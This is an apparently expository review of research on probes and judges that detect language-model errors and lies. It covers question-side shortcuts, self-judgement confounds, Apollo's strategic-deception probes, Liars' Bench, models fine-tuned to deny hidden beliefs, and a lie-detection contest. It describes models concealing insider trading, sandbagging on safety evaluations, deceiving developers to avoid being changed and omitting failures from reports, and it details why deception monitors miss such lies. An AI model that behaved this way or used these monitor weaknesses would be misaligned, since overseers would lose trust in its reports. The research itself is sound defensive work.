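*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes how a dataset can reward a detector for recognising questions, for example by their topic. Incomplete reference answers can contribute to this, because correct answers missing from the list are counted as hallucinations and a detector can learn in which domains this happens. The paper proposes the Approximate Question-side Effect, which estimates the combined influence of such shortcuts without manual inspection of the questions. The ICLR 2026 version, *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction*, concludes that existing detectors rely heavily on these shortcuts, which do not carry over to new domains.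 The question-only baseline above likewise dropped from 0.81 on TriviaQA to between 0.44 and 0.68 elsewhere.

The wording of a question can help predict whether a model will answer it wrongly. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each of 369,837 questions and sorted the questions into three risk classes by how many of the six answers were wrong. Questions that lacked specificity had 2.4 times the odds of being in a higher-risk class. Questions marked as answerable using another prompt had a third of the odds of other questions. Rare words made almost no difference. These are correlations in one model, but a probe that reads the question could use them.

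*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) compared probes with four question-only baselines, which used the question's words, its domain, its expected difficulty, and simple measurements such as its length. On 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline at predicting correct answers. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about facts from before the model's training cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions in that group. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between folds, and when Kazei repeated the analysis on random subsamples, only the margin for all 784 questions was clearly above zero.

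But the result depends on the model. These are the margins on TriviaQA and on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 points | +9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.8 points | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +24.9 points | +21.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusals left out | +20.8 points | +17.7 points |

Size cannot explain Llama's lead, because Qwen3-4B is the larger model. Kazei suspects the lead comes from a stage of Llama 3's training that taught the models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Llama refused 63 percent of the PopQA questions, but most of its lead remained when those questions were excluded.

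A baseline classifier trained on the words of a few hundred questions has no information about whether a name that wasn't in them is famous, but almost any language model does. Llama's margin over these baselines is therefore good evidence of information beyond the words of the question, but other language models may have the same information.

Kazei also found that, on the 784 questions, probes distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers better than the baselines did, by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma-2-2B. This is less surprising because the model produces the refusal itself, so its hidden states must encode the refusal at some point, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

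### Probes on another model

A stricter baseline replaces the model's hidden states with those of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on a model's own hidden states at the end of the question and others on the hidden states that outside models computed for the same question. Every probe predicted whether the first model would answer correctly. The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. An appendix adds results for the larger Qwen3-32B.

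On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over outside models. When the outside models included Qwen3-32B, the AUROC difference on factual questions ranged from −0.012 to +0.021 for the three smaller models, and only Gemma-2-9B had a clear gain.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference between own-model and outside probes. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems, so a sign that one would fail was also a good sign that the other would. They therefore scored the same probes, without retraining, only on questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The table gives the AUROC of the own-model probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers.

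| Model that answers | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5 percent, meaning that the own-model probe closes about 5 percent of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and 1. Llama's advantage of 0.018 on TriviaQA is 3.5 percent of that gap, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.49 and Llama's own probe about 0.50. The same calculation puts the own-model probes of the three smaller models between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 on all the factual datasets, so these probes do barely better than guessing on questions that divide the models.

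Selecting questions by disagreement also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, the first model fails whenever the outside model succeeds, so any sign specific to the outside model that it will succeed misleads the probe about the first model. The gap between the probes is still evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific information, but it is weak evidence about everyday use, where nobody knows in advance which questions the models will disagree on.

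Own-model probes showed no comparable advantage in mathematics. In the best layer, those of the three smaller models even trailed by 0.09 to 0.145 on GSM1K, although each pair of these models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what each model memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which is available to every model. In support, they report that reducing each question to its names and nouns preserved 54 to 75 percent of the probes' above-chance performance on factual questions and 76 percent on MATH, but none on GSM1K.

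*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) finds that when a model recalls a wrong association, its hidden states look the same as when it recalls a correct one. A probe that detects whether recall took place would miss such errors.

### Standalone score and added value

In October 2026, Li, Ma and Wang measured what hidden states add to a strong baseline. Their cybersecurity tasks were recalling catalogue numbers and answering multiple-choice questions. For each task, they trained a separate classifier on each of five kinds of information: the answer itself, its form, its full text, the output probabilities together with agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. Another classifier combined the five scores. They then retrained it with a sixth score, from a probe on hidden states.

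| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |

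Hidden states alone did far better on catalogue numbers than on multiple choice, but they added much less to the baseline because it was already close to perfect on catalogue numbers. The gains on the two tasks are similar as a share of the remaining distance to 1, so the gain of 0.004 on catalogue numbers does not mean that hidden states were useless there.

A standalone score measures how well errors can be detected from the hidden states alone, while added value measures how much worse detection would be without them. Neither number determines the other. For example, an output-based detector and a probe might each have an AUROC of 0.90. If both respond to exactly the same differences between answers, adding the probe gains nothing. If their scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, combining them gives an AUROC of Φ(√2 × 1.28), or about 0.965.

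A feature that has an AUROC of 0.5 by itself can still improve a classifier that uses other features. For example, token probabilities may be low because an answer is wrong or because it contains rare names. A feature that measures only how rare the names are could have no link to errors, but it would let the classifier correct the token probabilities for rarity.

The gain from hidden states also depends on what they are compared with, so a study can make them look more valuable by using a weaker baseline. When Li, Ma and Wang gave the baseline only the text of the option that Llama chose, instead of its full response, the gain rose from 0.039 to 0.060. Dropping the output probabilities and repeated samples also increased the gain, but it made the combined detector worse.

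In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. It answered "YES" every time, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, which suggested hidden knowledge. But the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO", which needs no probe, reached an AUROC of 0.887. "YES" had the higher score even for invalid conclusions, and moving the cut-off on this difference raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

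The probe beat the output scores by 0.076 for this model but by only 0.008 for the eight-billion-parameter version. A probe on Phi-3.5, a model from another developer, scored 0.990 on the same conclusions, so reading the verdict did not require this model's hidden states. When models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new data.

Pooling results across questions can hide a signal that helps distinguish between answers to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

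### The untrained-model control

A probe can score an AUROC above 0.5 even on the hidden states of an untrained network. Wang ran the same financial questions and answers through a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B as through the trained model, and fitted the same kind of probe. The probe on the untrained copy had an AUROC of 0.625.

A linear probe can learn which kinds of text go with wrong answers even from the hidden states of a network with random weights. Such a network assigns each token a random but fixed vector and mixes these vectors using random weights, so different texts still produce different vectors. The average hidden state over an answer therefore depends on which words and numbers occur and how often. Because each hidden state has thousands of values, the probe can recover some of this information.

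For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, the larger of the two financial datasets, the probe scored 0.786 on the trained model and 0.625 on the untrained network. Chance is 0.5, so more than 40 percent of the trained model's gain over chance is available without any learned knowledge of language or finance. The shuffled-label control in Wang's study did not reveal this, because it scored about 0.5.

The random network's score of 0.625 is a rough estimate because it comes from a pilot with 800 questions. The trained probe had 6,105, and a random network might do better with as much training data. The right score to compare against also varies between tasks. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, a baseline that used only word overlap reached 0.759.

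Wang's trained probes beat the untrained control even when given only the question and the filing, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.72 on FinQA. Including the answer raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 across the two datasets. This fits *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, which blocked attention between tokens and swapped activations to trace where such signals come from. It found one pathway that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and another that uses the answer alone.

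### Correctness or the model's own judgement

A probe may also respond to whether the model would endorse its own answer. Models usually endorse right answers and reject wrong ones, so ordinary test data cannot distinguish a probe for endorsement from a probe for correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, July 2026) tested probes on cases where endorsement and correctness conflict.

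Four models with up to 14 billion parameters gave eight answers each to mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu picked one right and one wrong answer per question, then asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed each was correct. Only clear verdicts counted, meaning a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. That leaves four groups:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
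|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A model that gives 197 as the product of 14 and 14 and then endorses it belongs in group C.

Lu first built a probe from the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, read before the model was asked for its verdict. A probe for correctness should rank group B above group C, the wrong answers that the model endorsed. But in all eight tests where the probe was trained on mathematics and tested on films, or the reverse, it ranked group C higher in 57 to 87 percent of pairs.

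Next, Lu used the group averages to separate the two influences:

judgement direction = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness direction = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

On conflict cases from the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441. The gap persisted when Lu controlled for answer length and token probabilities, and the same pattern appeared on two multiple-choice datasets.

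A direction with no information about correctness would score about 0.5. Scores far below that probably arise because the two directions overlap, so the correctness direction still responds to the model's judgement, which is wrong in every conflict case by construction. Logistic regression can partly correct for this overlap by reweighting the features, but a difference of averages cannot. Lu's result is therefore strong evidence against treating an averaged direction as a measure of truth, but weaker evidence that hidden states contain no separate information about correctness. Lu also selected the conflict cases, so the study does not show how common they are.

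Wang's results suggest that hidden states hold some information about correctness that is separate from the model's own judgement. On FinQA, 15 to 23 percent of the answers that a model repeated in all eight resamples were wrong. Among these consistent answers, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, while the best of the output signals, which included the model's own true-or-false verdict, reached 0.55 to 0.62. A probe that just followed the model's judgement would be unlikely to beat that verdict by so much. But the probes lost their advantage on the other financial dataset. The part of the signal that transfers between tasks may mostly reflect the model's judgement, while the information about correctness may be tied to the task.

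Researchers who report a correctness probe can check this by asking the model whether each answer is correct, then scoring the probe separately on the answers the model misjudges. A detector is also most useful for these errors, because asking the model would miss them.

### Is a hidden state cheaper to read?

Defenders of probes can reply that hidden states can be useful even if the question and the answer contain the same information. The model computes hidden states anyway, so reading the information from them may take less computation. In Wang's set-up, a probe adds one multiplication of two vectors per answer. Asking the model for a verdict adds a second pass over a text about as long as the original prompt and answer, and checking for consistency adds eight new answers.

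These savings don't reduce accuracy. If reviewers checked 20 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers on FinQA, they would catch 45 percent of its errors by following the probe's ranking, 37 percent by following the model's verdicts and 20 percent by picking at random. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe and a combination of output signals each caught 38 percent. A pre-answer probe can save even more, since a system can send a question elsewhere before generating an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 labelled questions were enough for robust performance.

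Needing little computation is a good argument for probes over repeated sampling, but a poor one for probes over surface and question-only baselines. Counting the words in an answer takes even less computation than a probe and works with models that are available only through a company's interface, where users cannot read hidden states. The output scores in the study by Villuri and colleagues also required no extra computation, and for the eight-billion-parameter model they were almost as good as the probe.

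A probe that takes little compute can still require a lot of work if it needs new labels for every task, as Wang's did. A probe that relies on a surface clue will fail when the clue disappears, as appears to have happened to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe on HaluEval when the model wrote its own answers.

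## Lie detectors that respond to something other than lying

Some researchers want probes to catch lies as well as mistakes. When a model hides a goal or misreports its own work, its text may look harmless, but these researchers hope its hidden states will reveal the deception. Lie detectors have all the problems of error detectors, plus the problem that a reference answer can establish what is true but not what a model believes.

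### False statements, lies and strategic deception

Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The statement is false whatever the model believes, so researchers need only a reference answer to label it false. It is a lie if the model believes the capital is Canberra. To label it a lie, researchers need evidence of that belief, which they usually get by asking the same question several times without any pressure to lie. It is strategic deception if the model says it to mislead someone in pursuit of a goal, for example if it is failing a test on purpose so that its developers leave it unchanged. To label it strategic deception, researchers also need evidence of the goal.

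An agent can strategically deceive its user without saying anything false, for example by leaving the part that failed out of its report on a long task. A model can also lie without deceiving anyone. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives an example from a lie-detection benchmark in which a model announces that it will answer deceptively and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie because the model states something it believes to be false.

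Training a model to say false things does not necessarily make it a liar. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to repeat it without any belief about the sky's color.

A test whose labels don't distinguish lies from other false statements can make a detector appear to recognize lying even if it can't. Most lies about geography are also false statements, so a fact-checker will catch them without any information about what the model believes.

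### Early truth probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that a classifier trained on hidden states could distinguish true statements from false ones. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later found that such a classifier often fails on negated statements when it is trained on affirmative ones, so part of what it learns is grammar.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA. It classified 82 percent of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but averaged only 54 percent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63 percent in both cases. The negations in TruthfulQA's right answers probably contributed to the probe's drop in accuracy.

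Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70 percent on kinds of task not in the training data. Liu and colleagues take this as support for a shared representation of truth. The support is fairly weak because GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong answers, and a style common to those answers would also carry over between datasets.

### Apollo's deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond true and false statements by training probes on two datasets. In the first, true scientific facts follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Because the same true facts follow both instructions, this set contains no actual lies, and a probe can learn only how the instruction changes the hidden states. The second set consists of short role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to deceive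 someone.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers still call this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

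Apollo Research's summary of its work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), lists several reasons for caution. The probe gave much lower scores to chat unrelated to deception, which suggests that it partly detects text *about* deception. It also flagged honest confessions of earlier deception. The probe trained on role-playing could separate deceptive responses from honest ones, but not from the control responses. GPT-4o, given only the transcript, did about as well as the best probes, although Apollo had put less effort into refining that baseline.

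Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, later found an error in how the released code set the threshold. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary responses. When they computed the percentile from response averages instead, the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

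The corrected threshold is stricter, so the old one must have flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary responses. The stricter threshold is surprising, because averages usually vary less than single tokens. Short replies may be the cause, since they add few tokens to the pool but count as much as long replies when each response has a single score. The threshold error does not affect the published AUROCs.

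### False alarms when deception is rare

A lie detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections, because most of the responses it checks are honest. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million responses, a detector with a 96 percent catch rate would flag 96 of the 100 deceptive responses. It would also flag 1 percent of the 999,900 honest ones, or about 10,000, which is roughly 100 false alarms for every deceptive response it catches.

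In general, if p is the share of deceptive responses, t the share of them that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (t·p)

With f at 1 percent, the results are:

| Deceptive responses | 96% caught | 73.2% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 104 | 137 |

The same detector could therefore be useful in an audit, where investigators ask pointed questions of a model they already suspect, but nearly useless for monitoring everyday traffic. When deception is rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching a few more lies.

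If 1 in 10,000 responses is a lie, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent to raise only one false alarm for each true one. Even if it raised no false alarms in testing, researchers would need to test it on about 30,000 honest responses to be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate was below 0.01 percent.

A second detector could check the flagged responses. If it also had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain. But two detectors that both respond to text about deception will make many of the same mistakes. Apollo also measured the 1 percent rate on chat unrelated to deception, so a company that monitors conversations about fraud or security should expect more false alarms.

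### Telltale text

Researchers often get a model to lie by instructing it to, and some models discuss the lie in their written reasoning. A probe can then succeed by responding to the instruction or the discussion. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this with probes for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that gives the behaviour away, such as system prompts (instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

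The paper also tests models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 on unfiltered text. This comparison changes the model as well as the text, and a model that has learned to fail certain questions automatically may have no hidden intention for a probe to detect. The filtering results are therefore cleaner evidence that the probes relied on visible words.

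*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. When the most predictive words were missing, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but ranked them in the wrong order. The paper presents this as a collapse, though probes that could no longer tell the groups apart would score near 0.5. Removing the words may have introduced a new clue that pointed in the opposite direction.

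Text can also reveal which model wrote it, and a lie detector may respond to that instead of to deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that a text-based sandbagging detector caught 89 percent of deceptive answers when the honest and deceptive text came from different models, but only 2 percent when both came from the same model.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and that a probe built on one family of models also worked on two others. The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so the paper padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until their lengths matched. This rules out length as the explanation, but the prompts still differ in content. An instruction to lie means the same thing in every language, so a probe that detects the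 instruction rather than the lie would transfer just as well.

### Compliance and role-play

In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues published *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. Three models answered 1,486 questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. The dataset includes only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and with the opposite answer in character.

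Whether a model is lying when it answers in character is debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model says as its ordinary assistant self, reasoning that the user receives the same misinformation either way.

Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on these answers. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a detector that used only the prompt would have scored 1. To remove this clue, the study placed both answers after the same character prompt and scored the probes again.

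It also built three tests that set truth against another property. In the compliance test, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, 13, appears in round brackets and the false answer, 11, in square ones. A detector of false statements should prefer the badly formatted 13. In the likelihood test, a series of earlier examples makes the false answer the more probable one, and in the belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately believes it. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

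| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
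| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The study's own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes in the table scored far below 0.5 on the compliance test, meaning they rated the correct but badly formatted answer as the lie. Only one earlier probe did well on this test, scoring 0.956, but it ranked answers the wrong way round on the original prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that the probes confuse dishonesty with disobeying instructions. The probes may also respond to bad answers in general, since using the wrong format is a kind of mistake.

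Compliance can't fully explain the failures on role-play. The probe with the worst compliance score, 0.032, did very well when both answers came after the same character prompt, even though the true answer goes against that prompt too. The "did you lie?" probe did much worse there despite a better compliance score. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but still scored 0.171 on the shared prompts, so something else must be causing its errors.

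The study trained its own probe on true and false statements plus a new kind of example, in which the system prompt calls for a false answer. For instance, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", but the right answer is "Yes", and the training data labels "Yes" as honest. The true answer in these examples is both disobedient and improbable, so the probe can't use obedience or probability as a sign of truth.

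The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because its training data targeted those two confounders. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is more impressive, because the training data contained no characters. Across the three models, the probe never averaged below 0.9, though it did worst on fictional characters. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that confounders they haven't identified could still make it fail, and they tested only single exchanges.

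### Rankings that reverse

A detector that scores well below 0.5 on new data is worse than one that has stopped working, because it tends to flag the honest responses. An independent researcher found such reversals using responses that Apollo had released, which cover role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. The researcher ran the responses through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two.

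The probes' average AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing their scores would give 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to reverse them would require labelled examples of sandbagging.

A follow-up on a three-billion-parameter Llama model used one probe on hidden states averaged over the whole response and another on hidden states averaged over the last four tokens. It also replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen option.

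| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The reversal on the original responses disappeared when the probe averaged over the last four tokens. The fixed sentence raised the score under one kind of averaging and lowered it under the other, so a researcher who had tried only one would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about the effect of format. A paper that reports a probe's layer and AUROC but not which tokens it averaged omits a choice that can completely change the result.

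The lies given to these small models came from a larger model, so the experiments don't contradict Apollo's results for Llama-3.3-70B. But the follow-up found a confound in the sandbagging data that matters for any detector tested on it. The questions came from two sets, one on general knowledge and one on dangerous knowledge, and most of the deceptive answers were to the dangerous-knowledge questions. Predicting deception from the question set alone gave an AUROC of 0.946. A detector of dangerous topics would therefore do very well on this test, and it is unknown whether any probe relied on topic. Comparing honest and deceptive answers within each set would help to find out, although one set has only 21 deceptive answers and the other only 29 honest ones.

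### Liars' Bench and models trained to lie

Apollo's own team selected the data behind all of its main results. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers test a detector on many kinds of lie that the detector's builders did not choose. In the benchmark's own evaluation, existing detectors that worked on one kind of lie often failed on another.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested six types of probe at two depths of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on four parts of the benchmark. They trained the probes on other data. For comparison, they also trained a probe on half of each part and tested it on the other half.

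| What the model lies about | Transferred probes | Probe trained on the same part |
|---|---|---|
| A property of its own, such as being human | 0.44–0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.29–0.61 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about dangerous knowledge | 0.31–0.64 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.12–0.42 | 0.94–0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues call the last column an upper bound. It shows that the hidden states contain something that separates the two groups, but this could be the topic or the wording as easily as the lie. In the last row, nearly every transferred probe scored below 0.2. The lies there are denials of dangerous knowledge, which resemble the polite refusals that models learn in training, while in the honest answers the model admits to the knowledge. A probe that associates deception with harmful subjects would plausibly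 rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

Label errors lower the scores in the third row. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key for this part of the benchmark, using responses from Llama-3.3-70B. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked as correct for 13 percent of the responses labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. If all those disagreements are real errors and the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, the formula from Santilli and colleagues gives a perfect detector an AUROC of 0.5 + (1 − 0.13 − 0.34) × 0.5, or about 0.77. That is close to the 0.75 to 0.82 in the table, although those figures come from a different model.

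The same team also questioned whether the models that earlier studies had trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said. The team found little evidence of this in seven families of such models, so it trained 13 new ones that state the hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model "knows" that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60 to 78 percent of cases when new questions required it.

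Detectors did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie:

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

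Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. Apollo's probe had an accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, which means that its scores still ranked examples better than chance but its threshold, set on ordinary chat, was in the wrong place. An auditor with some labelled examples could move the threshold and recover part of the lost accuracy.

Fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same lies about gender, Apollo's probe scored just 0.68, so it detected this kind of lie poorly even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe kept an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

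A fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect model's reasoning, reached an accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Selection bias raised this figure, because the researchers had discarded responses in which the reasoning did not reveal the model's belief, and those would have been the hardest for this detector to classify.

More encouragingly, all four of the study's detectors tended to do better on more capable models. This test covered 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, but only prompted lies. Each question appeared once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying, so the label could be inferred from the prompt, as in the role-play data. The detectors may do better on more capable models simply because those models represent their instructions more clearly.

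### The Aletheia contest

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build the best lie detector. Nineteen teams took part. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a weaker judge, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. The white-box track also allowed access to hidden states and output probabilities. EleutherAI, which led both tracks for most of the month, reports that a team had to beat four baselines to win a prize, but its results table lists six, three for each track.

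The two validation sets, Iris and Notus, differed greatly in difficulty. These are AUROCs averaged over three suspect models:

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, the best black-box baseline | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Best probe baseline | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook both EleutherAI entries, scoring about 0.95 and 0.97. Teams could submit a new detector every half hour and see its score, and EleutherAI alone built about 290 detector modules, so the leaderboard scores contain some selection bias. That bias is unlikely to explain a gain as large as the one on Notus, from 0.556 to 0.885. The organisers will decide the final placings on unreleased test data, which will give more informative scores.

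Probes did poorly and judges did well. EleutherAI's main method has the judge answer the question itself, break the suspect's reply into separate claims and decide whether any claim is false or misleading. The white-box entry added the suspect model's own verdict on its reply, taken from its output probabilities. It used a probe on hidden states only when a conversation involved tools and contained no claim that the judge could check, so the entry's small advantage is weak evidence about the usefulness of hidden states.

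After the contest, EleutherAI ran five of its probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones on at least one. These reversals match those in Apollo's data and in Liars' Bench, and EleutherAI found them despite having a strong incentive to make probes work.

A judge can also succeed without detecting lies. Most lies in the contest's development data were false statements about the world, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta, and a model that knows some geography can mark these as false. EleutherAI wonders how far its method actually detects lying.

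One of its experiments shows how much shared knowledge can help a judge detect lies. The team chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma-3-27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. It then paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer, which is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. Three judges still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Predicting from whether a judge could answer the question itself gave a higher AUROC, about 0.82. Question difficulty is again the confounder. Models tend to know the same things, so a claim of ignorance is suspicious when the question is easy.

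That is a legitimate clue, and a human interrogator would use it too. But it will fail when the suspect knows something the judge doesn't, which is likely if the suspect is the more capable model or if it is lying about its own goals.

### Anthropic's study

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026, tested whether more realistic training data would solve the transfer problem. The team collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In some settings, the model contradicted a fact it had stated under neutral conditions. In others, it denied an ability, agreed with a user's mistake or gave a false account of its reasoning.

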